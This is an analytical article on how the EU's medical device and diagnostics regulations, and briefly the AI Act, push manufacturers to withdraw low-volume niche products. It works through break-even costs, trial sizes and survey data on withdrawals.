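# When strict safety rules remove useful products with few users: medical devices, diagnostics and AI

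## What medical device and AI rules require before a product may be sold

By December 2022, Osypka, a small German company that makes devices for surgery on newborn babies, had withdrawn five product lines from the European Union, some after more than 30 years on sale. Fick (2022) reported for Reuters, in *Medical device makers drop products as EU law sows chaos*, that the company could not afford the new certificates EU law had begun to require.

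Cases like this raise the questions of when strict safety rules remove useful products and whether the removal raises or lowers total risk. The second question has no obvious answer, because a rule can make the remaining products safer while patients who relied on a lost one turn to something worse. *EU must prevent medical devices for children from disappearing, say doctors groups* (Fick, 2023) reports that in June 2023 the European Academy of Paediatrics and 22 other medical associations warned the EU's health commissioner that they expected avoidable deaths and serious injuries among children because devices were disappearing. Their letter was a forecast, and any estimate of total risk also has to include the safety gains from the same law.

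Niche products, meaning those with few users or few sales a year, are the most exposed because much of the work the law requires before the first sale is the same whether the manufacturer expects to sell fifty units or fifty thousand.

### How EU device law works

In European Union (EU) law, a medical device is almost anything its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, from sticking plasters and wheelchairs to pacemakers, body scanners and medical apps. The main law is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR). A companion regulation from the same year, the IVDR, covers in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood.

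Before selling one of these products, the manufacturer must show that the product meets the legal requirements, through a procedure called conformity assessment. *Orphan Medical Devices and Pediatric Cardiology* (Melvin, Kenny and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this system, in which no public agency approves the product, with that for most new drugs, which the European Medicines Agency approves. For all but the lowest-risk products, a notified body, which is a commercial organisation independent of the manufacturer, must check the manufacturer's work. National authorities designate notified bodies, and the manufacturer chooses one and pays its fees. Once the notified body issues a certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE marking on the product and sell it in every member state.

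How much the notified body examines depends on the risk class, which follows from the device's intended purpose and inherent risks.

| MDR class | Risk | What the notified body examines | End of the transition for devices approved under the older rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Usually nothing; sterility, measuring accuracy or reuse where these apply | End of 2028, where the device needs a notified body |
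| IIa | Low to medium | The firm's quality management system, and the technical file of at least one device per category | End of 2028 |
| IIb | Medium to high | The quality management system, and the file of at least one device per generic group; for most implants, every file | End of 2027 for most implants, end of 2028 for the rest |
| III | High | The quality management system and every file | End of 2027 |

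A quality management system is the set of documented procedures a firm uses to control design, suppliers, testing, changes and complaints. Reviewing every file instead of a sample matters a good deal to a firm with many small variants of an implant, because one review no longer covers the whole range. Diagnostics have their own four classes, A to D, which reflect the danger to public health as well as to the patient.

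Each file must contain clinical evidence, meaning enough clinical data, of good enough quality, to judge whether the device is safe and gives patients the benefit the manufacturer claims. The manufacturer proposes how much data is enough and must justify that amount. It can use published studies of an equivalent device and earlier trials. For implants and class III devices, the MDR also requires a clinical investigation, in effect a trial on patients. Exceptions include a modified version of the manufacturer's own device, if the notified body accepts that it is equivalent to the original.

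A manufacturer may not know what evidence will satisfy the notified body. Melvin and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the EU had no technical specifications for particular types of device, and that a firm could not get advice from a notified body before submitting its application. If objections remained after about three rounds of questions, the notified body rejected the application. The process could take 18 months for a high-risk device. A large firm can recover from a wrong guess about the evidence more easily than a firm of twenty people can. Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology companies, about 90% of them small or medium-sized, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

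The manufacturer's duties continue after the sale. It must keep collecting and reviewing experience with the device, which the law calls post-market surveillance, and report serious incidents to the authorities. It must also keep the technical file available for ten years after the last unit goes on the market, or fifteen for an implant. A certificate lasts at most five years and renewal requires a new assessment, so the product must earn enough to cover that cost too.

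### Why the EU replaced its older rules

Until the MDR took effect, devices came under directives, EU laws that each member state writes into its own national law. The first two dated from 1990 and 1993, and a third, from 1998, covered diagnostics. They were mainly meant to ease trade by replacing differing national standards with one set of requirements, and they required little clinical evidence. According to Melvin and colleagues, high-risk devices could reach patients without a prior clinical study, based on laboratory tests or a claim of equivalence to another device. These loose requirements helped inventive firms get products out quickly, but also led to more safety alerts and recalls than among devices first approved in the United States.

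Two failures turned opinion against the directives. In 2010, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was found to have filled breast implants with industrial-grade instead of medical-grade silicone, according to *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*. *EU postmarket surveillance plans for medical devices* reports that more than 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants, which were prone to rupture and caused inflammation. The other failure involved artificial hips in which metal moved against metal. As the surfaces wore, particles leached into the surrounding tissue and weakened it, and implants failed. Manufacturers had often obtained approval for these hips by claiming they were equivalent to established ones, while advertising them as an advance. According to *The need of innovation and of preservation of well-established techniques*,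 this contradiction exposed patients to risks that no long-term study had examined.

PIP was a fraud, while the hips lacked enough clinical evidence. A better trial of PIP's approved design would not have revealed that the factory was using the wrong silicone. An inspection might have, and the MDR provides for unannounced visits and sample tests. Nicola Osypka, whose father founded the German firm, complained to Reuters of "a law created to stop one criminal company's actions". That is a fair description of PIP, but the demand for clinical studies, which her firm said it could not afford, addresses the hip failures much more directly than the fraud. Both cases also raised doubts about how carefully notified bodies had been working, and *The Challenges for Manufacturers of the Increased Clinical Evaluation* traces the stricter law to the public and political pressure that followed.

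The new law is longer (175 pages in the EU's official journal, against about 80 for the two device directives together) and stricter at several points. It requires more clinical evidence and moves some products, including reusable surgical instruments, into classes that need a notified body for the first time. This was the largest change for diagnostics, since few tests had needed one under the 1998 directive. Notified bodies also had to reapply for designation under tougher supervision, and many did not return or took years to do so. There had been 96 at one point under the directives. Melvin and colleagues counted 31 with MDR designation in July 2022, and the Commission counted 51 by December 2025, with 19 for diagnostics.

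The MDR provision that most affects old niche products required every device already on sale to be assessed again. When the United States introduced its first device law in 1976, it let existing devices stay on the market, an arrangement known as grandfathering. The MDR had no such exemption, so a catheter that had been in use for three decades needed a new certificate, just as a new invention did. The case for reassessment is that the metal hips also had valid approvals, and years on the market prove little if nobody has collected the results. But firms must pay to document products whose safety may never have been in doubt.

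### Deadlines, and why they kept moving

The EU adopted both regulations in April 2017. It planned to apply the MDR from May 2020 but delayed it by a year because of the pandemic, and it applied the IVDR from May 2022. Legacy devices, which had been approved under the directives, could stay on sale until 26 May 2024. By December 2022 it was clear that most would not have new certificates by then. There were about 25,000 old certificates, and Fick reported that manufacturers had applied to replace about 8,000 of them and had obtained fewer than 2,000 new ones.

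The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) therefore moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskier classes and the end of 2028 for the others. To qualify, a manufacturer had to have a quality management system in place and an application lodged by 26 May 2024, and a signed agreement with a notified body by 26 September 2024. The device had to keep meeting the old directive, pose no unacceptable risk, and undergo no significant change in design or purpose. The extension did not help firms that could not afford to apply, and the limit on design changes could delay safety improvements while the other firms waited.

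The EU also postponed its deadlines for diagnostics twice. The first extension, in January 2022, set dates from May 2025 for the riskiest tests to May 2027 for the least risky. The second, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1860* (2024), moved the deadlines to the end of 2027 for class D, the riskiest, the end of 2028 for class C and the end of 2029 for lower classes (QbD Group, *Publication of Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2024/1860*). Legislators granted the second extension because, according to the regulation's text, "many safe and critical" tests would very likely go uncertified otherwise, which would remove them from the market.

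Extensions can help with one cause of these delays, lack of readiness, but not with the other, the cost of certification. The Commission told Reuters in 2022 that there were too few notified bodies and that manufacturers had prepared badly. Frank Matzek of Biotronik, a German maker of cardiac devices, replied in effect that a delay would not reduce the cost of certification. The Commission has since moved closer to that view. Its 2025 proposal describes the repeated extensions as a short-term measure that could not solve the structural problems. It also cites an evaluation which found that the regulations were making devices safer, but often at disproportionate cost, and that certain innovative and niche devices had become harder to obtain. Among other changes, the proposal would create easier routes for devices that treat rare conditions.

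### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, takes the same general approach to artificial intelligence. Its strictest product rules apply to high-risk AI systems, of which there are two kinds. The first is stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's credit. The second is AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where that product already needs an outside assessment. Most medical AI is of the second kind, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, because software that reads scans or supports clinical decisions generally needs assessment by a notified body under the MDR. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of the data behind it, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. The system must be adequately accurate,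 robust and cybersecure, and the developer must monitor it after release. High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment before sale, though for most stand-alone systems the developer does this itself.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. On 29 June 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, gave final approval to an amendment that postpones them. The Council's press release of that day, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records that the amendment took effect in late July, three days after its publication. Taylor Wessing attributes the delay to technical standards, guidance and assessment bodies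 that were not ready, problems that the MDR also had. Manufacturers of medical AI lobbied unsuccessfully to be covered by the device rules alone. They will have to satisfy both laws, although the Commission may waive particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes similar ones. Because developers have not yet had to comply, there is more evidence from medical devices of how such rules affect small markets.

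### What counts as a withdrawal

Withdrawal, in the commercial sense, is a manufacturer's decision to stop supplying a product to a market. In the MDR, the word means any measure that stops a device in the supply chain from going further, typically because something is wrong with it. The commercial sense is the relevant one for the effects of cost. Manufacturers often withdraw a device in this sense without announcing it, by letting its certificate lapse, after which hospitals can no longer buy it. Since the 2024 amendment, a manufacturer has had to give six months' notice, and give the authorities its reasons, but only if it can foresee that ending supply may cause serious harm.

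A ban is an authority's decision, and a recall brings back products that users already have. Both normally reflect a judgement about safety, unlike a withdrawal for cost. These categories are easy to confuse afterwards. Three companies used to sell balloon catheters in Europe for opening a passage between the upper chambers of a newborn's heart, but by 2022 Melvin and colleagues knew of only one still available. Technical faults had led to recalls of the other two, although their disappearance looks like an effect of the MDR. A shortage is different because supply is expected to resume, though that may not matter to a doctor who needs the device today.

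Some products never reach the market. *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers* surveyed 35 companies that make medical software. Of the 26 that had planned a launch, six had cancelled one because of the MDR. Of the 23 that had ever had more than one product, eight had discontinued at least one. Six of the 35 had withdrawn a product from the EU, or were doing so, while still selling it elsewhere. The sample is small and the companies reported their own motives, but cancelled launches were nearly as common in it as discontinued products, and counts of lapsed certificates miss them.

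## How fixed compliance costs remove products with few buyers

A manufacturer that must either get a new certificate for an old device or drop it compares what the device will earn while the certificate lasts with what the certificate will cost. Earnings rise with the number of units sold but most of the cost does not, so the manufacturer can end up dropping a safe device with few buyers and keeping a worse one with many.

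### The break-even volume

Let q be the number of units a firm sells each year and m the margin on each one, meaning the price less the cost of making and delivering it. Let T be the life of the certificate in years, F the initial cost of getting it and u the yearly cost of keeping it. The product earns its place if

q × m × T > F + u × T

Dividing both sides by m × T gives the break-even volume, the yearly sales at which the margin just covers the compliance cost:

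q* = (F / T + u) / m

Design and tooling costs are left out because a firm that has sold a catheter for thirty years paid them long ago and cannot recover them by withdrawing it. A new device still has to earn them back. *Do Regulatory Changes Seriously Affect the Medical Devices Industry?*, a study of the Czech market, estimates the cost of launching a new class III device at 1 to 4 million euros for a small or medium-sized firm.

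The most recent figures for F and u come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a survey for the European Commission. Manufacturers of devices (152) and diagnostics (49) answered the survey, but far fewer reported costs.

| Certificate | Initial cost in euros, median (average) | Yearly upkeep in euros, median (average) | Firms answering, initial cost / upkeep |
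|---|---|---|---|
| Device: product | 100,000 (194,785) | 30,000 (46,264) | 46 / 43 |
| Device: quality management system | 50,000 (88,867) | 30,000 (40,694) | 52 / 54 |
| Diagnostic: product | 48,500 (50,228) | 20,000 (29,508) | 15 / 14 |
| Diagnostic: quality management system | 60,000 (73,102) | 30,000 (40,141) | 17 / 16 |

Based on median costs, a firm pays 100,000 euros for a device's product certificate plus 30,000 a year for five years. That totals 250,000 euros, or 50,000 a year without discounting. At a margin of 200 euros a unit, the firm must sell 250 units a year to break even. If it sells 60, its margin totals only 12,000 euros a year, and it would need about 833 euros a unit to break even. Diagnostics cost less to certify but usually earn less per unit. At the median costs for diagnostics, a firm with a margin of 20 euros a test must sell 1,485 tests a year to break even.

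These thresholds are rough. Using averages instead of medians raises the break-even volume from 250 to about 426 units a year. Individual firms reported initial costs between 15,000 and 1.3 million euros, and upkeep between 1,000 and 215,500 euros. The break-even volume ranges from 20 units a year with the lowest answer for each cost to nearly 2,400 with the highest. The institute excluded answers of zero and warned that this might push the figures up. But the figures are also biased downward, because only firms with certificates could report what one cost, which leaves out firms that gave up after seeing a quotation.

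MedTech Europe's *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024), from the industry's trade association, gives a much higher average regulatory cost under the MDR, about 4.8 million euros over five years, although the components listed, including recertification, add up to 5.3 million. Nearly three quarters of this is the pay of the manufacturer's own staff, which some firms may have left out when the Austrian institute asked for "direct" costs. But the total combines a quality system certificate with a product certificate, and either can cover thirty devices or more. Almost half the respondents were large companies, and the association was campaigning for lighter rules. The figure is a poor guide to the cost of one small product, but it does suggest that 250,000 euros is too low for a firm that has to write most of its documentation from scratch.

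Upkeep costs the firm in the example more per year than the initial certificate does, which limits how far a longer-lasting certificate could lower its break-even volume. The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), a staff paper published with its reform proposal, describes replacing recertification every five years with a lighter periodic review and removing the general limit on a certificate's life. The European Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). If the firm could spread its 100,000 euros over ten years instead of five, its break-even volume would fall from 250 units to 200. However long the certificate lasted, the volume could not fall below 150, because covering the 30,000 euros of yearly upkeep takes the margin on 150 units.

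### What raises or lowers the threshold

A firm with many products can share part of the cost among them. MedTech Europe found that notified bodies charged 72,000 euros on average for an MDR quality system certificate that covered one or two devices, and 192,000 for one that covered a hundred or more. The fee per device was therefore at least 36,000 euros in the smallest ranges and less than 2,000 in the largest. (Fees differ so much for other reasons that the number of devices explains little of the overall variation.)

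The same effect appears in the Austrian medians. A quality system certificate costs 50,000 euros plus 30,000 a year, which averages 40,000 a year over five years. If the upkeep figures for the two certificates do not overlap, a firm with a single product has to sell 450 units a year to cover annual costs of 90,000 euros. A firm with twenty products has to sell only about 260 units of each, because each product's share of the quality system cost is 2,000 euros a year.

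Shared costs can also take several products off the market at once. Suppose a firm has three devices that each earn a margin of 60,000 euros a year and cost 50,000 to certify. Each device covers its own certification, and together they leave 30,000 euros. But the firm's quality system costs 40,000, so it loses money and would do better to withdraw all three. With five such devices, it would stay in the market. This may partly explain why 10 of the 35 software companies in *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers* were planning or considering closing altogether.

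The manufacturer of the device that sells 60 units a year could cover its shortfall of 38,000 euros by charging another 633 euros a unit. The total is very little across the whole EU if the device saves even one newborn from a second operation, and some hospitals would pay the increase if asked. But a hospital that receives a fixed sum for an operation has to find the difference elsewhere in its budget, and purchasing rules or a long contract may prevent a rapid increase. No single buyer represents all 60 patients, who may be in twenty countries, each with its own rules on reimbursement. *Non-thermal ablation and drug delivery by electroporation*, a review of treatments that use short electric pulses, describes separate evidence packages and business cases for each country, often with local clinical data. Preparing them is another fixed cost, and a firm with 60 sales may find that it exceeds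 the extra revenue from a higher price. The users of a product that disappears under these conditions may well have valued it at more than it cost to keep.

Staff time is a different kind of limit from money, because a firm may be unable to hire more people in time. In MedTech Europe's survey, 86% of large device manufacturers and 91% of small and medium-sized ones had difficulty finding qualified regulatory staff. When the Austrian institute asked how long it takes to prepare an MDR application, the most common answer was six to twelve months. If a firm has three devices that all sell more than their break-even volume, but its team can prepare only two applications before a deadline, it will leave out the device that earns least. The same engineers may also be needed to design new products, and a notified body's invoice does not include the cost of delaying those products.

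Waiting affects new products more than old ones, since a legacy device can usually stay on sale during its transition period. Of the 108 device manufacturers that answered the Austrian institute, 54% said they needed 19 months or more from signing an agreement with a notified body to receiving both certificates. Notified bodies gave shorter times, most often 13 to 18 months, but the two groups may have counted from different points. The maker of a new device has to spend money long before the device earns any. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the break-even volume in the example rises from 250 units to about 282, and a two-year wait between payment and the first sale raises it to about 310. That increase is moderate for a firm with other income, but a start-up may run out of cash before its certificate arrives.

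Large companies could easily pay any of these sums, but they drop niche products too. DePuy, Stryker and Integra have withdrawn their thumb, wrist and radial head (elbow) prostheses from Europe, and *The need of innovation and of preservation of well-established techniques* attributes this to both the market's limited profitability and the more complex regulation. Such companies consider whether the same money and staff would earn more elsewhere. One firm told the Austrian institute that it had stopped selling a low-volume device in the EU to concentrate on the United States. According to MedTech Europe, the share of large device manufacturers that preferred the EU for a first approval fell from 72% before the MDR to 39% after it, while the share that preferred the United States rose from 14% to 44%. Foreign markets can also help companies keep a European certificate, because more than a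 hundred jurisdictions accept the CE marking in full or in part and sales there help cover the certificate's cost.

Some firms will keep a product that loses money. A surgeon who relies on a company for the smallest size of an implant may also buy the ordinary sizes from it, so dropping the smallest could cost the company more than 38,000 euros a year in other sales. The company may also want to avoid a reputation for abandoning sick children. Such goodwill is hard to measure, and it depends on someone in the company continuing to argue for the product.

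Instead of withdrawing a product, a manufacturer can sell a reduced version of it. Interviewees in *Navigating Medical Device Certification* described developers who removed functions or changed a product's stated purpose so that it needed no certification or remained in a lower class. A manufacturer can also keep a device on sale but stop claiming that it suits a rare condition. People with that condition then lose an approved product, even though no certificate lapses.

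### Evidence as a second fixed cost

The certification figures above probably do not include a new clinical trial. In the Austrian survey, the median cost of writing a class III device's clinical evaluation, a written review of the evidence, was only 50,000 euros. The European Commission estimates that generating the evidence costs between 125,000 and 1.5 million euros for a device and between 200,000 and 300,000 euros for a diagnostic. It estimates that a typical clinical investigation of a class IIa device, with about 50 patients, costs 500,000 euros, or 10,000 euros per patient.

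Adding a trial of that size to the earlier example brings the total to 750,000 euros over five years. The firm must then sell 750 units a year at a margin of 200 euros, or earn 2,500 euros on each of the 60 units it sells a year. It doesn't have to repeat the trial for the next certificate, so the yearly cost falls if the product stays on sale longer, but it has to find the money for the trial at the start.

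A trial costs about as much for a rare condition as for a common one because the number of patients it needs depends on the size of the effect and not on how many people have the condition. Suppose that 20% of patients suffer a serious complication with the existing treatment, and a manufacturer wants to show that its device reduces this to 10%. The standard approximation for the number of patients in each of two equal groups is

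n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two complication rates. The value 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.20 and 0.10, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196 patients in each group and 392 in all.

If 20,000 people a year need the treatment, the 392-patient trial must enroll about 2% of one year's patients. If only 60 newborns a year need it, there will be just 300 patients during the certificate's five years, which is too few for the trial. Even if every family agreed to take part, recruitment would last six and a half years. At 10,000 euros a patient, the trial costs 3.92 million euros. Spread over ten years of sales, that is about 20 euros a unit for the common condition and more than 6,500 euros a unit for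 the rare one.

Rare harms are just as difficult to rule out. A study needs 299 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects one patient in a hundred, and that is nearly everyone who would need the device in five years.

EU law does not require a trial of 392 patients. The manufacturer can argue for a smaller one, and the Commission's typical investigation has only about 50 patients. But a study of that size provides limited evidence. If none of 50 patients has a device failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. A very large benefit is easier to demonstrate. If the existing treatment fails in 60% of patients and the new one in 20%, the same formula gives about 20 patients in each group. The Berlin Heart EXCOR, a pump that supports failing hearts in children, received a US exemption in 2011 after a study of 48 children. *Orphan medical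 devices* notes that the exemption was based on "probable benefit" and that full approval followed in 2017, once longer-term evidence was available.

The error rates in the formula are conventions, and a regulator could accept higher ones for small groups. A wrong decision about a device for 60 children a year harms fewer people than the same mistake about a device for 20,000, so each additional trial patient adds less benefit. But each of the 60 would then have a greater chance of receiving a device that does not work, and children with rare diseases already receive many treatments that nobody has tested properly. I do not think statistics can settle how much risk it is fair to ask a patient with few alternatives to accept.

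An old niche device may have treated enough patients to provide clinical evidence, but often nobody recorded the results. Sixty uses a year for thirty years, for example, would have provided 1,800 cases, which is ample. Half the device manufacturers in MedTech Europe's survey reported that a notified body had seriously challenged their clinical evaluation at least once. Of those who went on to rate the obstacles for legacy devices, 60% said the lack of evidence from the device's years on the market was a major one. Records of use outside a device's approved purpose, which is common in children, may not help much. *Orphan and paediatric medical devices in Europe* (Melvin, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) cites a position paper in which the notified bodies' association warns that such data are often not good enough to support firm conclusions.

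Dividing patients into subgroups makes the shortage worse. One manufacturer of absorbable bone screws and plates told the Austrian institute that it lacked clinical data for every combination of use, patient group and type of operation, and that the studies would cost too much relative to revenue. If each of four combinations needs its own 50 patients, the firm needs 200 patients but sells no more screws.

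### Why low revenue is a poor guide to danger

The break-even formula does not measure harm. Two devices with the same sales, margin and compliance costs get the same result, even if one is excellent and the other injures people. A higher risk class raises the cost of certification, but good and bad heart valves are in the same class.

A device's danger affects a firm's decision to apply mainly by raising the chance that the application fails. Suppose a firm expects a 50% chance of success, pays the 100,000 euros either way, and pays for upkeep only if it succeeds. Its break-even volume rises from 250 units a year to 350. A manufacturer that knows its device performs badly should expect a lower chance of success, so it needs higher sales to make an application worthwhile. Lawsuits and recalls also reduce the margin on a dangerous product. To this extent, the rules discourage bad devices more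 than good ones even before a notified body reviews the application.

A device for a rare condition can face the same poor odds as one with bad data because few patients have used it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a firm gave up because its data were bad or because it had little data.

Low sales and poor quality also coincide when doctors have moved to something better. An outdated device may sell 60 units a year because only a few hospitals have not replaced it, and withdrawing it then does little harm and perhaps some good. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of the two regulations records that manufacturers repeatedly cite low sales and low revenue as reasons for withdrawals, but also the end of a product's life cycle. It concludes that nobody can yet credibly estimate how much the regulations alone have reduced availability, partly because supply problems and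 changes in demand affect it too.

Compliance costs alone give patients almost no protection from an unsafe device with large sales, because its maker can afford them. PIP, for example, sold enough breast implants to have paid for certification many times over.

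## How many devices and tests left the EU market, and the reasons given

In the latest survey for the European Commission, 73 of the 152 device manufacturers that answered had stopped supplying at least one product to the EU market since 2021. The Austrian National Public Health Institute published the results in July 2026, with data up to the end of October 2025. It asked the 73 firms for up to three main reasons. The most common, named by 46 firms, was that revenue did not justify the cost of reapproval under the MDR. Low sales were named by 37 firms, and a recall or safety concern by one.

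Only five of the 73 said they had dropped orphan or niche devices. This is hard to reconcile with doctors' reports and with the prediction that fixed compliance costs affect small markets most.

The table shows these answers alongside those from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's previous round, which ran to October 2024. It also includes answers from makers of diagnostic tests, and it covers only completed withdrawals.

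| Reason for withdrawal (number of firms naming it) | Devices, to Oct 2024 (78 firms) | Devices, to Oct 2025 (73 firms) | Tests, to Oct 2024 (24 firms) | Tests, to Oct 2025 (30 firms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue does not justify cost of reapproval | 61 | 46 | 15 | 0 |
| Low sales | 31 | 37 | 14 | 19 |
| Low profitability | 19 | 19 | 6 | 4 |
| Replacement by an updated or new product | 19 | 16 | 12 | 17 |
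| End of the product's life cycle | 18 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Supply, materials or production costs (three answers combined) | 10 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decision or advice of a national authority | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall or safety concern | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

For devices, the pattern fits the break-even calculation. At least ten firms in the later round must have named both low sales and the cost of reapproval, since 46 and 37 add up to 83, ten more than 73. But we can't tell from the answers how many of these products would have left the market anyway.

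The survey also doesn't establish that 72 of the 73 firms withdrew only safe devices. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's questionnaire had no option for a lack of clinical evidence. A manufacturer whose data were too weak for the MDR could truthfully give cost as its reason if the missing trial would have cost more than the device earned. Firms also have little to gain from volunteering a safety problem in a survey for the Commission, even a confidential one.

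The survey shows that notified bodies rejected few applications. Three of the 152 device manufacturers reported refusals, four in total, and attributed two of them to a shortage of resources at the notified body. Most withdrawals were therefore the manufacturers' own decisions, made without any outside body having found fault with the product.

The two survey rounds do not show a trend because different firms answered them. Both covered the whole period since 2021, so the number of firms reporting orphan losses could not have fallen from nine to five if the same firms had answered twice. The number of Spanish respondents rose from 18 to 43 while the number of French respondents fell from 40 to 20, and the share of large companies dropped from 31% to 24%.

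### Diagnostic tests

Withdrawals were more common among test makers. Of the 49 that answered the latest survey, 30 had stopped supplying at least one test since 2022, compared with 24 of 60 a year earlier. None of the 30 said that an orphan or niche test was affected. Twenty-two of the 49 expected to drop tests in the coming months, and two of them expected to lose orphan or niche tests.

Low sales and replacement by newer products are the most common published reasons for withdrawing tests, and the cost of reapproval does not appear. Its absence is difficult to believe, because a year earlier it was the most common reason, named by 15 of 24 firms that had stopped supplying tests and 18 of 22 that planned to. The 2026 questionnaire still offered it as an answer. The number of reasons per firm also fell from 2.3 to 1.6, while it hardly changed among device manufacturers. One would expect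 this pattern if the answers about reapproval had been left out of the chart by mistake. Until the institute explains their absence, the chart is weak evidence that the IVDR's costs no longer matter.

Despite the missing answers, replacement does seem to matter more for tests than for devices. In both rounds, at least half of the test makers gave it as a reason, compared with about a quarter of device manufacturers. Some of these replacements are ordinary progress, and a laboratory loses nothing when it receives a better version of a test. But the IVDR can also hasten replacement, because a firm with an old and a new version of a test is unlikely to pay to certify both.

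Nine of the 30 firms had withdrawn tests that were made by another company and sold under the firm's own brand. The maker may still sell the original under its own name. A hospital could then keep using the test, but might have to change supplier and check the test again in its own laboratory.

Rough product counts are available for tests. In 2021, before the EU first postponed its deadlines for existing tests, MedTech Europe forecast that manufacturers would withdraw 22% of the tests on the market. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey to October 2024, 60 manufacturers offered 11,562 tests, of which 9,662 needed a notified body's certificate under the IVDR. The manufacturers planned to move 7,265 tests to the IVDR. If all of those needed a certificate, the manufacturers did not plan to move about a quarter of the tests that needed one.

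This figure is close to the forecast but does not confirm it. It covers what firms intended to do, and it includes tests due for replacement, since the same firms planned to seek certificates for 395 new tests. Thirteen of the 60 firms also said they planned to move no tests, which could mean that they were giving up, had already finished or had nothing to move.

In the latest round, 13 of 49 makers said that they had moved, or planned to move, no more than a tenth of their old tests. Six of the 49 had no old tests on the market, and some or all of those six may be among the 13, so the figure does not necessarily mean that a quarter of makers are withdrawing most of their old tests.

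### Industry, consultancy and doctors' surveys

Other surveys give more alarming figures, two sets of which come from industry. MedTech Europe's *Survey report analysing the availability of medical devices in 2022* (2022) appeared two years before the deadline then in force, and the association ran another survey in 2024. The German industry bodies BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH published *Impact of EU Regulations MDR (2017/745) and IVDR (2017/746) on innovation* (2025), which covers Germany, Austria and Switzerland. *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* (2026), from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, summarises a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission.

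BioMed Alliance, an umbrella group of 36 European medical and research societies, presents the users' side in *Clinicians concerned about limited availability of medical devices*. The Austrian National Public Health Institute also questioned hospitals and health professionals.

| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedTech Europe, 2022 | Device manufacturers with an estimated 60–70% of market revenue | Reducing the range | More than 50% of firms planned to; those firms planned to drop 33% of their devices | Planned |
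| MedTech Europe, April–May 2024 | Makers of orphan devices, among 138 device manufacturers | Moving orphan devices to the MDR | 52% would move all of them, 29% none | Planned |
| EY, 2023–2024, in RAPS | 470 respondents to an online survey | Reducing the range after the regulations | 57% had done so | Completed |
| BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH, June–August 2025 | 245 manufacturers, 22 of them with orphan devices | Dropping orphan devices because of the regulations | 14 of the 22 had done so | Completed |
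| BioMed Alliance, August–September 2022 | 314 people, mostly clinicians, specialists and laboratory professionals | Devices no longer available for clinical use | 53% had experienced this | Already unavailable, for any reason |
| Austrian National Public Health Institute, August–October 2024 | 55 hospitals, health professionals and other bodies | Trouble obtaining devices in the last six months, linked to the MDR | 45% had experienced this | Includes temporary shortages |

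The planned withdrawals in the first row date from before the EU extended its May 2024 deadline. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey to October 2024, 51 of 161 device manufacturers and 34 of 60 test makers said the extension had affected which products they would move to the new regulation. Nobody appears to have followed up with the firms surveyed in 2022 to find out how many of the planned withdrawals took place.

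A firm may also announce a withdrawal it would rather avoid. In 2022 the industry was pressing for a later deadline, and a long list of threatened products was its best argument. The plans may still have been sincere, but they depended on the rules staying the same, so they are weaker evidence than actual withdrawals.

EY's result covers cuts companies had already made, but its breakdown by company size is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 57%. According to RAPS, 69% of large companies had reduced their product ranges, compared with only 13% of small and medium-sized ones. Those figures average 57% only if nearly four fifths of the respondents were large companies, yet most companies in the industry are smaller. Either large companies were heavily overrepresented in the sample or the percentages have different denominators. The summary also gives the share of companies that had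 stopped production as 17% in one place and 24% in another.

The doctors' survey is more useful on consequences than on causes. Of those who answered, 71% could use another device instead. Only a third of that group said the alternative worked as well, while 45% said it did not and the rest did not know. The devices they named included balloons, heart valves and surgical robots, which are not niche products.

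The BioMed Alliance concluded that most of the reasons given were related to the MDR, but its figures support this only on a generous reading. CE marking and the MDR made up 16% of the answers, and the capacity of notified bodies 10%. Another 18% were manufacturers' own decisions to discontinue a device, and some of those decisions will have been unrelated to the regulation. In 23% of cases the doctor had no explanation. Shipping problems, missing materials, the pandemic and a lack of stock together came to 28%, more than the two plainly regulatory answers combined. The survey took place in late 2022, when supply chains were still disrupted, so it probably mixes permanent withdrawals with shortages that later ended.

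After those shortages ended, BioMed Alliance's *Review of the EU medical device regulations* (2025) still listed disappearing devices among health professionals' concerns.

### Shares of firms and shares of products

Most of these percentages are shares of firms, which can differ widely from shares of products. MedTech Europe's figures for 2022 illustrate the difference. If half of all firms drop a third of their devices, and all firms have ranges of the same size, the market loses about a sixth of its devices. The loss could approach a third if the firms making cuts have much larger ranges than the others, or be very small if they have much smaller ones.

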